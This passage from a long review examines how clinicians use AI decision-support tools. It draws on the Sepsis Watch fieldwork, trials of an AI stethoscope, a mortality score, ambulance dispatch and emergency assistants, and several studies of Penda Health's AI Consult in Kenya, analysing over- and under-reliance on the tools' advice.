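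Emergency doctors at Duke told Sandhu and colleagues that they were already good at recognising sepsis, and that the Sepsis Watch tool would be more useful to trainees or to other hospitals. Yet Duke had started the project because its performance in detecting and treating sepsis was comparatively low. The doctors may still have been partly right about their ability to recognise sepsis, since the clinicians who planned Sepsis Watch blamed most failures on treatment that nobody followed through. Researchers with only the interviews would have had no reason to question the doctors' assessment of their own skill.

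Interviews are especially poor at revealing over-reliance, because people can't report an influence they didn't notice. At Emory, 79% of respondents agreed that over-reliance on AI endangers patients, but that is a view about clinicians in general and doesn't show whether the respondents over-rely on AI themselves. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that professionals may accept an AI's answer blindly, yet nearly all the disengaged radiologists they describe were ignoring it. We have therefore learned much more from fieldwork about why people ignore advice than about why they follow bad advice.

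The researchers were seldom outsiders, either. The team that built Sepsis Watch wrote the main account of it, four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped to design it, and several of the Emory researchers work on the trial that supplied their mock alerts. An anthropologist with independent funding did observe Sepsis Watch, but on a smaller scale than at Urbanside, with 27 interviews and just over 30 hours of observation. Still, staff at Duke, in Thailand and at Leiden all received advice they lacked the authority to act on, although the tools, countries and research teams were different. The problem is therefore unlikely to have been peculiar to one hospital or invented by one group of interviewees, though we can't tell from this how common it is.

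The choice of sites probably hides some failures. Duke could assign skilled nurses to watch a screen, create a full-time post to support the project and have its own developers maintain the software. A hospital with no nurses to spare might send the same model's warnings straight to doctors, who might cancel them as they do other alerts.

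## Randomised trials in clinics and emergency services

Fieldwork can show why staff reject a tool, but not whether using it would have helped patients. To test that, researchers randomly assign the tool to some practices, hospitals or patients, so that, apart from the tool, the groups differ only by chance.

### What a trial of an optional tool measures

A trial can randomly offer doctors a tool, but it can't make them take its advice. Because an intention-to-treat analysis includes patients whose doctors never switched the tool on, its result depends both on how good the tool is and on how much people use it. For a diagnostic device, the relation is simple:

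overall ratio of diagnoses = 1 + *f* × (*R* − 1)

Here the device multiplies diagnoses by *R* among the patients it examines, and *f* is the share of all diagnoses that those patients would account for without it. Suppose a device doubles diagnoses (*R* = 2), but doctors use it only on patients who would account for a tenth of them (*f* = 0.1). Total diagnoses rise by 10%, the same increase as when doctors use a much weaker device (*R* = 1.1) on every patient (*f* = 1).

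A health service deciding whether to buy the device needs the combined figure, because it will be giving the device to similar doctors. An engineer wants to know *R*. Looking only at patients whose doctors used the device doesn't give a reliable estimate of *R*, because doctors choose which patients to use it on, so the comparison is no longer random.

### The AI stethoscope

The British stethoscope trial, TRICORDER, had very different results on the two questions. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive the device or carry on as usual. The 96 that received it had about 702,000 registered patients, and the other 109 had about 851,000.

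In the trial's protocol, published under the same main title, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) describe what using the device involved. It worked as an ordinary stethoscope. To get the AI's result, clinicians also needed an app on their own phone, a Bluetooth connection and a 15-second recording from the upper left edge of the breastbone, which algorithms on a remote server then analysed. Each practice had one training session. Clinicians decided for themselves when to use the device, and Kelshiker and colleagues warned that setting no expectation of use might limit how long clinicians kept using it.

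In *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Hinze reports on a trial in which 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations over 12 months. Practices with the AI-enabled stethoscope detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which was not a significant difference. Detection rates for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease did not differ significantly either.

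The clinicians averaged 13 examinations each, or about one a month. The practices averaged 11 a month each, and the organisers had planned to step in if a practice fell below five. Use was uneven, and after a year 70% of the practices had stopped using their stethoscopes or used them infrequently. Most of the English districts that tried the Leeds abdominal-pain program had also dropped it within a year.

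The device seemed to greatly improve detection among the patients examined with it. Kelshiker and colleagues compared them with similar patients from the control practices and found that detection was 2.33 times as high for heart failure (95% interval 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as high for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as high for valve disease. News reports from a conference in August 2025 presented these figures as a success, and the manufacturer's announcement, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), gives them without the overall result.

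In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this comparison is no longer randomised. A GP may have used the stethoscope because the patient was breathless or had swollen ankles, whereas patients in the comparison group needed only one face-to-face appointment, which could have been for something unrelated, such as a sore knee. Researchers can match patients on age and medical history, but not on what the GP noticed during the appointment. A GP who already suspected heart failure might also have ordered the blood test without the device. Lumley adds that the analysis covers only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers could not link the others to their records.

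The overall result also makes a true doubling hard to believe. The examinations covered at most 1.8% of the patients registered with the 96 practices. If the device multiplied heart-failure diagnoses by 2.33 and the overall ratio was no higher than 1.02, then *f* was at most 1.5% (0.02 ÷ 1.33). The examined patients would then have had no more than an average risk of heart failure, even though GPs were choosing people with symptoms. Examinations late in the year had less time to lead to a diagnosis, but even if only half of the year's diagnoses could follow an examination, these patients' risk would still be less than twice the average. A multiplier of 1.28, the bottom of the range for examined patients, fits much better because it allows *f* to be as high as 7%. This is only a rough check, since the true overall ratio could lie above the top of its confidence interval, but it suggests that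 selection accounts for much of the apparent benefit.

The trial doesn't show that the device is useless, either. It was designed to detect a 22% rise in diagnoses. If the patients examined with the device would otherwise have accounted for a tenth of all diagnoses, the device would have had to more than triple detection among them to produce that rise. Doctors' low use of the device is well established, but it is unclear how much the device would have helped. Many reports nevertheless concluded that the technology worked and the doctors failed to use it.

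About two-thirds of the heart-failure warnings were false alarms, which is part of that uncertainty. Digital Health reports that the researchers advise against using the device for routine checks on people without symptoms. A correct warning only started the usual process of a blood test, a heart scan and a specialist's review. According to the protocol, 10% of patients complete that process on time, so some correct warnings may not have led to a recorded diagnosis before the trial ended.

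Hinze also describes a study of a similar device in which trained coordinators, instead of GPs, examined 357 patients aged 50 or over. There were only 13 audible cases of significant valve disease, of which the device detected 12 (92.3%) and an ordinary stethoscope six (46.2%). The device also raised false alarms in 13.1% of patients without the disease, compared with 4.4% for the ordinary stethoscope. Because coordinators did the extra work, the study measures what the device can detect but not whether a busy GP would take the time to use it.

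An AI tool has increased diagnoses in primary care before. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a randomised trial, completed in 2021, of software that screened electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Among 22,641 patients of 120 primary care teams, doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1% with the software and 1.6% without it. Clinics already record electrocardiograms, so nobody had to get used to a new device. The trial's results also covered about 190 patients per team, whereas TRICORDER's covered more than 7,000 per practice, most of whom nobody examined. Some of the difference between the two results may therefore come from which patients were included.

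### A mortality score that changed one plan

In MARS-ED, a trial in Maastricht in the Netherlands, doctors saw the RISKINDEX score as part of the trial procedure, so low use can't explain the result. The score estimates an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days from age, sex and at least four routine laboratory results. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, doctors would see the score after about two hours.

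In ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,303 patients to care with or without the score. The score predicted death with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' own answers to questions such as how worried they were. Yet it changed the treatment plan for just one of the 644 patients whose doctors saw it. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups, and 45 patients died in each.

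The doctors may have learned nothing new from the score in the 46.8% of cases where it matched their expectations. They had already examined the patient and formed a preliminary plan, so leaving that plan alone was not a rejection of the advice. But the score was higher than expected in 26.6% of cases and lower in 24.6%, about 330 patients in total. At most one of these unexpected scores changed anything, and a lack of new information can't explain that.

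The doctors may have disbelieved the surprising scores, or believed them and still had no reason to act. Suppose a doctor admits anyone with more than a 5% risk of death and estimates a patient's risk at 10%. If the score is then 20%, the doctor can fully accept it and would still admit the patient. Doctors also can't tell from a risk of death which treatment would reduce it. The trial can't separate disbelief from having no reason to act. Doctors rated the score's added value at a median of only 2, which would fit either explanation.

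Timing may have mattered too, since people who answer before seeing advice may stick to their own view. The Maastricht doctors already had an opinion and a plan when they saw the score, and may have begun acting on that plan. An earlier score might have influenced them more, for better or worse, but it could not have appeared before the laboratory results.

### Choosing which patient gets the ambulance

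Swedish ambulance dispatchers in the MADLAD trial followed a risk score most of the time. The trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), studied moments when an ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. The screen then randomly either marked the patient with the highest predicted risk or showed no advice. The dispatcher consulted the nurses who had assessed the patients before sending the ambulance.

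The researchers judged each choice by vital signs recorded later, usually by the ambulance crew on arrival. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, or one equally sick, in 68.3% of 660 situations with the advice and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have done so in 55.7%. The difference between the two groups is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill the gaps can change whether the result is significant. They stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis.

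The evidence that the tool influenced dispatchers is much stronger. They chose the patient with the highest score in 80.9% of situations when they could see its advice and in 54.0% when they could not, a comparison that ordinary records of use lack.

Dispatchers would have done better still by always following the tool, which would have been right in 72.2% of situations. The whole shortfall of 3.9 percentage points comes from the 19.1% of situations in which they overrode it, so in those situations the tool's choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. By the usual definition, they also over-relied on the tool, since these figures imply that they followed at least 45% of its wrong advice. As in the example of the three colleagues, people can over-rely on a tool and still lose accuracy by overriding it.

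Dispatchers could use the colour of a mark on the screen to judge when to override the model. Red meant that the model was confident, and orange that it was less so. The model's choice was right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, but dispatchers followed it about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). The colour alone did not help them identify the cases in which their own judgement was more useful.

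Some dispatchers may have tried to work around the random assignment to get the tool's advice. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons, nearly all because the dispatcher had run another one involving the same patients before sending an ambulance. In 200 of them, the first attempt had been assigned to the group without advice, which is more than would be likely by chance. The tool also seemed to save time. The typical delay between pressing the button and dispatching the ambulance was 96 seconds with advice and 202 without, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

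MADLAD's result was favourable partly because the trial randomised situations only after a dispatcher had opened the tool and asked for a comparison, so situations where dispatchers didn't open it could not dilute the effect. TRICORDER counted every patient of a practice, even if nobody there used the stethoscope. If dispatchers opened MADLAD's tool in only a third of suitable situations, giving it to a whole dispatch centre would improve decisions by about 2 percentage points instead of 5.8.

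Dispatch staff don't always welcome such help. An earlier randomised trial by Blomberg and colleagues tested an alert that a caller might be describing a cardiac arrest, and found no effect. Spangler and colleagues report that this was attributed to low compliance by the nurses. A nurse who received that alert was already talking to the caller, whereas the MADLAD tool compared patients whom several nurses might have assessed. A dispatcher using MADLAD may therefore have had less evidence of their own to weigh against the tool's output.

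### Changing treatment without changing outcomes

A trial in South Australia found that AI advice can change what doctors do without any visible benefit to patients. The tool, RAPIDx AI, helped emergency doctors interpret a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle, by classifying the likely kind of injury. A heart attack caused by a ruptured artery plaque can raise troponin, but so can kidney disease, sepsis or hard exercise.

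The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reports that researchers randomly assigned six hospitals to have the tool and six to continue as usual. Among 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem, 26.0% in the hospitals with the tool died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or had an unplanned cardiovascular readmission within six months, compared with 26.4% in the other hospitals.

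Treatment differed more between the two groups of hospitals. Angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, is known to help with one kind of heart attack. Doctors performed it on 5.2% of the patients who did not have that kind in hospitals with the tool, and on 9.4% in the others. Of the patients whom the tool classified as having a plaque-rupture heart attack, 82% received statins in hospitals with the tool and 68% in the others. Each group had only six hospitals, so a few with unusual habits could have produced part of these differences.

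The lead researcher, Kristina Lambrakis, said that improving outcomes would probably require doctors to adopt the advice more fully. That may be right, but even full adoption might have changed six-month outcomes very little. Avoiding an unnecessary angiogram saves money and spares the patient discomfort and some risk, but it rarely prevents a death. Statins prevent heart attacks, but mostly over years, and only a minority of patients in the main analysis had the type of heart attack for which the trial reported more statin treatment.

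### Use that fades

The steepest recorded fall in use was for SHAKED, an assistant built from several language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the evaluation, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. For four weeks, one of two parallel units in a busy emergency department had access to the assistant. The study followed 1,138 patients but did not randomise them, so the units may have differed in other ways. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

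Doctors' use of the assistant fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. It also fell within shifts, with the odds that a doctor would open the assistant dropping by 28% for each additional hour at work. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the fall within shifts to fatigue, which is plausible, but the work also changes during a shift. Near the end, doctors may be finishing with patients they have already asked the assistant about, or the department may have filled up. Fatigue is a weaker explanation for the fall from week to week, since doctors normally start each shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the assistant helped with. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations, so they had not given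 up on it altogether.

Poor advice seems an unlikely cause, because expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. But doctors can have good reason to stop asking for even appropriate advice if it repeats what they were about to do, as the MARS-ED score often did.

The GPs in TRICORDER had less chance to learn this, because they averaged only 13 examinations each in a year and few could have seen enough results to judge the stethoscope's accuracy. One or two false alarms might have put some of them off, but the reasons they gave concerned their workflow. Some of the decline may also have been sensible, if GPs stopped recording patients without symptoms and used the device for more likely cases.

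Use doesn't always decline over time. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that it rose over three months in a network of Kenyan clinics. In MADLAD, Spangler and colleagues found no significant change over nearly four years in how often dispatchers followed the advice. Their best estimate was that the odds of following it fell by 2% a month. If so, the odds would fall by about 60% over 46 months, which could mean going from following 87% of the advice to following 73%. The data can't rule out either that decline or steady reliance. They also leave out dispatchers who stopped pressing the button, so they would miss the kind of decline that TRICORDER and SHAKED recorded.

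### Timing, effort and room to act

The five studies differ in when the advice arrived, what it took to get it and what staff could do with it.

| Study | When the advice arrived | What it took to get it | What it could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRICORDER | During the examination | Phone app, Bluetooth and a 15-second recording | Whether to order a blood test and scan | Use faded; no overall rise in diagnoses |
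| MARS-ED | After the doctor had a plan | Almost nothing, as the trial supplied it | No particular action | One plan in 644 changed |
| MADLAD | When an ambulance became free | Selecting patients and pressing a button | Which patient went first | Sickest patient chosen 5.8 points more often |
| South Australia | While doctors interpreted a blood test | Not reported | Angiograms and drugs | Treatment changed; outcomes did not |
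| SHAKED | During the emergency visit | Opening the assistant | Various decisions | Use fell by more than half; same length of stay |

Effort can't be the whole explanation, because the Maastricht doctors received their advice with almost no effort and it made no difference. Good timing wasn't enough either, because most practices stopped requesting the stethoscope's result even though it arrived while the GP was still deciding whether to investigate. MADLAD took little effort to use and recommended which patient to choose at a moment when somebody had to decide. Staff at Leiden had a prediction about hospital beds but no comparable decision that they were free to make.

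The five studies can't establish which feature mattered most, because the tools, staff and illnesses also differed. A wider review found a similar pattern, but its evidence is not much stronger. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 studies and found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with integration into electronic records, attention to workflow and clinician involvement than with accuracy alone. Only eight of the 20 studies that evaluated a tool's real-world impact had tested it live or prospectively.

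Tying a prediction to one specific action may help. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes an American study of 20,506 patients by Manz and colleagues, in which a machine-learning system triggered reminders to clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their illness and wishes. The share of patients with a documented conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Some of that rise probably had other causes, since the raw figures imply that the odds more than quadrupled, while the adjusted odds were 2.6 times as high. Like the doctors in Maastricht, these clinicians received a computer's judgement about very ill people, but theirs came with a request for something they could do at the next appointment.

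## One clinic network in Kenya, studied in four ways

Most tools in this field have been studied by one method in one place, which makes it hard to tell whether two results differ because of the tool or the method. At Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, researchers have studied one tool, AI Consult, in four ways: a review of records, a study of uptake with interviews, a rollout to half of the staff and a randomised trial. They found that clinicians left a lot of useful advice unused, and that some harmful advice ended up in the final notes.

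Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a supervised internship, and they diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

### From a button to a traffic light

The first version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when officers asked for it. They typed notes into the patient's electronic record, clicked a button and chose a comprehensive review several paragraphs long, a one-paragraph summary, a treatment plan or, from September, a critique of the notes. The software sent the notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model, and the answer appeared in a text box for the officer to use or ignore.

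The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to another, the software sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the officer can click or ignore. Red, for serious concerns, opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer can still keep the original decision. If they change it, the software checks the record again.

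*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how small details decided whether staff could use the advice. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Officers who saw no alert waited in case one was coming, so Penda added the green tick. After the launch, so many officers used the tool at once that answers arrived too slowly to be useful, and engineers had to rewrite the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

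### Why officers asked for advice, and why they didn't

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the tool's first version rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the record review, reports use in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024, and Korom and colleagues give about 60%. The figures probably cover different months and kinds of visit. Use also varied between clinics. In September, officers at one clinic used the tool in 80.6% of consultations and those at another in 40.7%. The clinics all had the same software, so its quality can't explain that gap.

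The researchers interviewed or observed 42 staff at eight clinics, including 26 clinical officers. Twenty people said the tool complemented their own judgement, 13 said it prompted steps they had overlooked, and eight said they learned from it. Nine thought it could make consultations longer, while 13 said it saved time they would otherwise have spent getting a second opinion from a colleague. The tool therefore partly replaced conversations between colleagues, and nobody studied what officers lost or gained by having fewer of them.

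Officers tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. Other obstacles were slow internet and advice that did not fit local practice, such as recommendations for drugs unavailable in Kenya. The model once misclassified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Seven people recalled being sceptical of the tool at first or afraid that it would replace them. These feelings faded with training and support from colleagues.

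Obong'o and colleagues conclude that overconfidence will be a problem for tools that give advice only on request, because officers who feel sure will not ask. That is plausible, but the interviews can't show that the confidence was misplaced. Checking this would require reviewing the visits in which officers did not ask, and the record review covered only visits in which they did.

Officers rated 31% of the answers and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs up, so their ratings were little help. The study did not examine whether officers had come to depend on the tool.

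### Was harmful advice really more persuasive?

For the record review, Kenyan doctors compared the notes officers wrote before and after seeing the first version's advice in 1,469 visits. In 917 of those visits (62%), the officer made no changes in response to the advice.

The reviewers judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). The final notes fully reflected this advice in 25 of those visits and partly in 42. Follow-up checks found no patients harmed as a result.

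Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 answers and found none harmful. If 7.8% of answers were harmful by the same standard, only about one in 3,000 audits of that size would find none. The two groups must therefore have used different standards or reviewed different kinds of answers. The outside reviewers counted leaving out an important possible diagnosis as harm, and such omissions accounted for about a third of the harmful answers.

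Useful advice often had no effect. In 118 visits, the advice led the officer to remove or reduce a risk in the original notes. In another 362, the officer kept to a potentially harmful plan although the tool had offered helpful guidance. By the usual definitions:

over-reliance = 67 ÷ 115 = 58%

under-reliance = 362 ÷ (118 + 362) = 75%

The review contrasts the 58% with 22% for beneficial advice and concludes that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. The 22% appears to be 118 divided by the 547 visits in which the original notes raised a safety concern, but some of those visits had no helpful advice to follow. Counting only the 480 visits with helpful advice raises the figure to 25%, which barely narrows the gap.

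A bigger problem is that the numerators were counted differently. Harmful advice counted as adopted if it was reflected in the final notes, but helpful advice counted only if the officer changed the notes and reduced a risk. A later audit of the 37 most serious cases found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who left the notes unchanged could therefore be counted as adopting harmful advice, but was counted as ignoring helpful advice. Since officers usually left the notes unchanged, this alone could make harmful advice look more persuasive.

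The observed rate of 58% could arise even if officers were no readier to accept bad advice than good. Suppose they adopt a quarter of the changes the tool suggests, whether good or bad, and 44 of every 100 harmful answers merely endorse the existing plan. Those 44 would all remain in the notes, and officers would adopt 14 of the other 56, for a total of 58. Schemmer and colleagues tried to remove this kind of coincidental agreement from laboratory experiments.

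The review does not report how many of the 115 answers were endorsements, so the calculation shows only that the conclusion does not follow from the counts. In at least one case, an officer followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. The gap is also smaller for complete adoption, since officers fully adopted 22% of the harmful advice and fully removed the risk in 14% of visits with helpful advice.

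Under-reliance was the more common failure in absolute terms, with 362 missed opportunities to reduce risk and 67 harmful recommendations in the final notes. Following every AI answer would have reduced risks in those 362 visits but put harmful advice into the notes of 48 more visits. Whether that would be a good trade depends on how serious the harms were, which was often a judgement call for the reviewers. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 most serious cases.

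### Getting officers to act on red alerts

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues analysed nearly 40,000 visits by 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

In the first month, officers received training but little further encouragement. The software ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could see what alerts those officers would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red alert unresolved, or "left in red", so showing the alerts seemed to make almost no difference.

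Penda then began what Korom et al. call active deployment. Respected colleagues and branch managers explained the tool and coached officers individually. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Each officer also received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them.

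| | First month | After active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, officers with the tool | 35–40% at the start | 20% |
| Visits left in red, officers without it | 35–40% at the start | 40% |
| Reduction in history-taking errors | 17% | 32% |
| Reduction in errors in choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% | 13% |

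The 16% and 13% reductions are relative, comparing officers who had the tool with those who did not. The published results imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

The fall in red alerts is good evidence that officers changed their behaviour, but it is less clear that coaching caused all of the change. During the first month, Penda also made the software faster, adjusted the thresholds and fixed alerts that did not appear reliably. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains that officers ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were, but some officers may never have seen them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit that month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending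 oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

The before-and-after comparison of errors is also imprecise. The estimated treatment effect rose from 4% to 13%, but judging by the published margins of error, a rise that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the true effect had not changed.

Officers may have learned from the alerts too. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. But the tenth of officers who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first and then slipped back. Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had lost interest in the tool altogether.

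Ranking staff by unresolved alerts rewards officers for clearing them even when the model is wrong, a drawback the study did not measure. When a visit ended with a red alert about treatment, the doctors found a treatment error 68% of the time. In the other 32%, the officer may have been right to leave the alert unresolved, and a manager who wanted no unresolved alerts would be pushing the officer to change the treatment anyway.

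OpenAI, which had an interest in a good result, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect against much of the possible bias. But the tool could still have improved the notes more than the care, because the doctors saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger reduction may be because a language model had already been checking the notes of officers with the tool.

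### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the tool in a trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had access to it. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

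Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the notes of officers who had the tool. These officers had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating as officers without it, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the direction of the result reversed. The estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two groups had quite different mixes of clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group.

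An uneven split of patients across clinics can reverse a trial's overall result. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and the tool cuts both rates by a quarter, to 3% and 0.75%. If 60% of the tool group but only a third of the comparison group attend the first clinic, the overall rates are 2.1% with the tool and 2.0% without it. The tool looks slightly harmful although it helps at both clinics. The trial's adjusted estimate is therefore more informative than the raw percentages, but it is still compatible with no benefit.

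The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The table, based on counts published by Agweyu and colleagues, shows whether the physicians thought the officer's response was justified.

| Officer's response to the red alert | Alerts | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
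| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The physicians judged 716 responses unjustified, and in 701 of these the officers had left out some or all of the advice. Under-reliance was again the main failure, even though officers could not avoid seeing the alert. But the physicians could see the model's advice when they made these judgements, so it may have anchored them too.

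In at most 15 of the 1,000 cases, an officer fully followed advice when the panel thought they should not have. That doesn't prove officers were good at spotting bad advice, because there was little of it to spot. If all 15 cases came from the 42 unsafe alerts, officers would have fully accepted 36% of those alerts.

### Why the answers differ

The four studies examined different visits, under different conditions, and judged them by different outcomes.

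| Study | Version | Visits examined | Encouragement to use the tool | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record review | First | Those where the officer asked for a comprehensive review | Training | Safer notes |
| Uptake study | First | All visits, plus interviews | Training and support from colleagues | Use |
| 2025 rollout | Second | All eligible visits by participating officers | Coaching and ranking after the first month | Fewer errors in the notes |
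| Randomised trial | Second | Patients who agreed to take part | Nothing added for the trial | Fewer treatment failures |

The record review is hard to generalise from because officers chose when to request a comprehensive review. These reviews made up only 15% of requests to the first version, and some officers told Obong’o and colleagues that they saved them for complex cases or for learning. Most preferred the one-paragraph summary. Officers may have overlooked useful suggestions in the longer reviews that they would have noticed in a shorter answer. The 38% of visits in which officers changed their notes also cannot be compared directly with the 77% of red alerts that they followed at least partly in the trial, because red alerts concerned only serious problems.

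Treatment failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If the tool reduced failures by 16%, as it had reduced diagnostic errors in the rollout, the tool group would have about 79 failures instead of 94. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such groups by about 13 failures, so the trial could easily miss a real reduction of 15. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

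Better decisions may also have little effect on these outcomes. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another investigator, points out that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that led to a diagnosis of a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine 14 days later.

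Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. In the rollout, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. An officer who follows good advice and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic may therefore leave the patient less satisfied and more likely to seek care elsewhere.

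Finally, the rollout and the trial differed in how hard Penda pushed staff to use the tool. Penda's normal audits and feedback continued during the trial, but Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice. In the rollout, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and most of the extra time came in visits where the software ran many checks. In the trial, the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Officers in the trial may have spent less time on alerts, although the two studies may also have timed visits differently.

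Some officers in the trial's comparison group may have used the tool before, since the trial began four days after the rollout ended and in largely the same clinics. Anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more alike. To find out how much the coaching matters, Penda would have to give every officer the software and randomly choose which ones also received coaching.

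## Reputation, legal blame and the duty to oversee: surveys and mock cases

Penda ranked its clinical officers, which gave them a reason to follow the tool even when they thought it was wrong. Colleagues, patients and courts can also give people reasons to follow or avoid a tool, whatever the quality of its advice. Researchers can rarely observe these pressures directly, so they usually describe a fictional doctor or employee and ask people to judge that person.

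### What patients and colleagues think of doctors who use AI

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) ran four such experiments for *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*. In the first two, students imagined having a possible ankle fracture or blood clot and read about a doctor who used no decision aid, an unspecified aid, or one developed at a prestigious medical centre. The third experiment made the same comparison with 74 patients in a clinic waiting room. In the fourth, 131 medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed one, or overruled one by treating the patient more or less aggressively than it advised.

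In every experiment, participants rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability. They rated doctors who used an aid lower even when it came from a prestigious source or the doctor overruled it, so a doctor could apparently lose standing just by consulting one.

Consulting a person doesn't seem to hurt a doctor's reputation in the same way. In later experiments, reported in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) found that participants rated a doctor who used a computer lower than an unaided doctor, but rated one who asked an expert colleague no lower.

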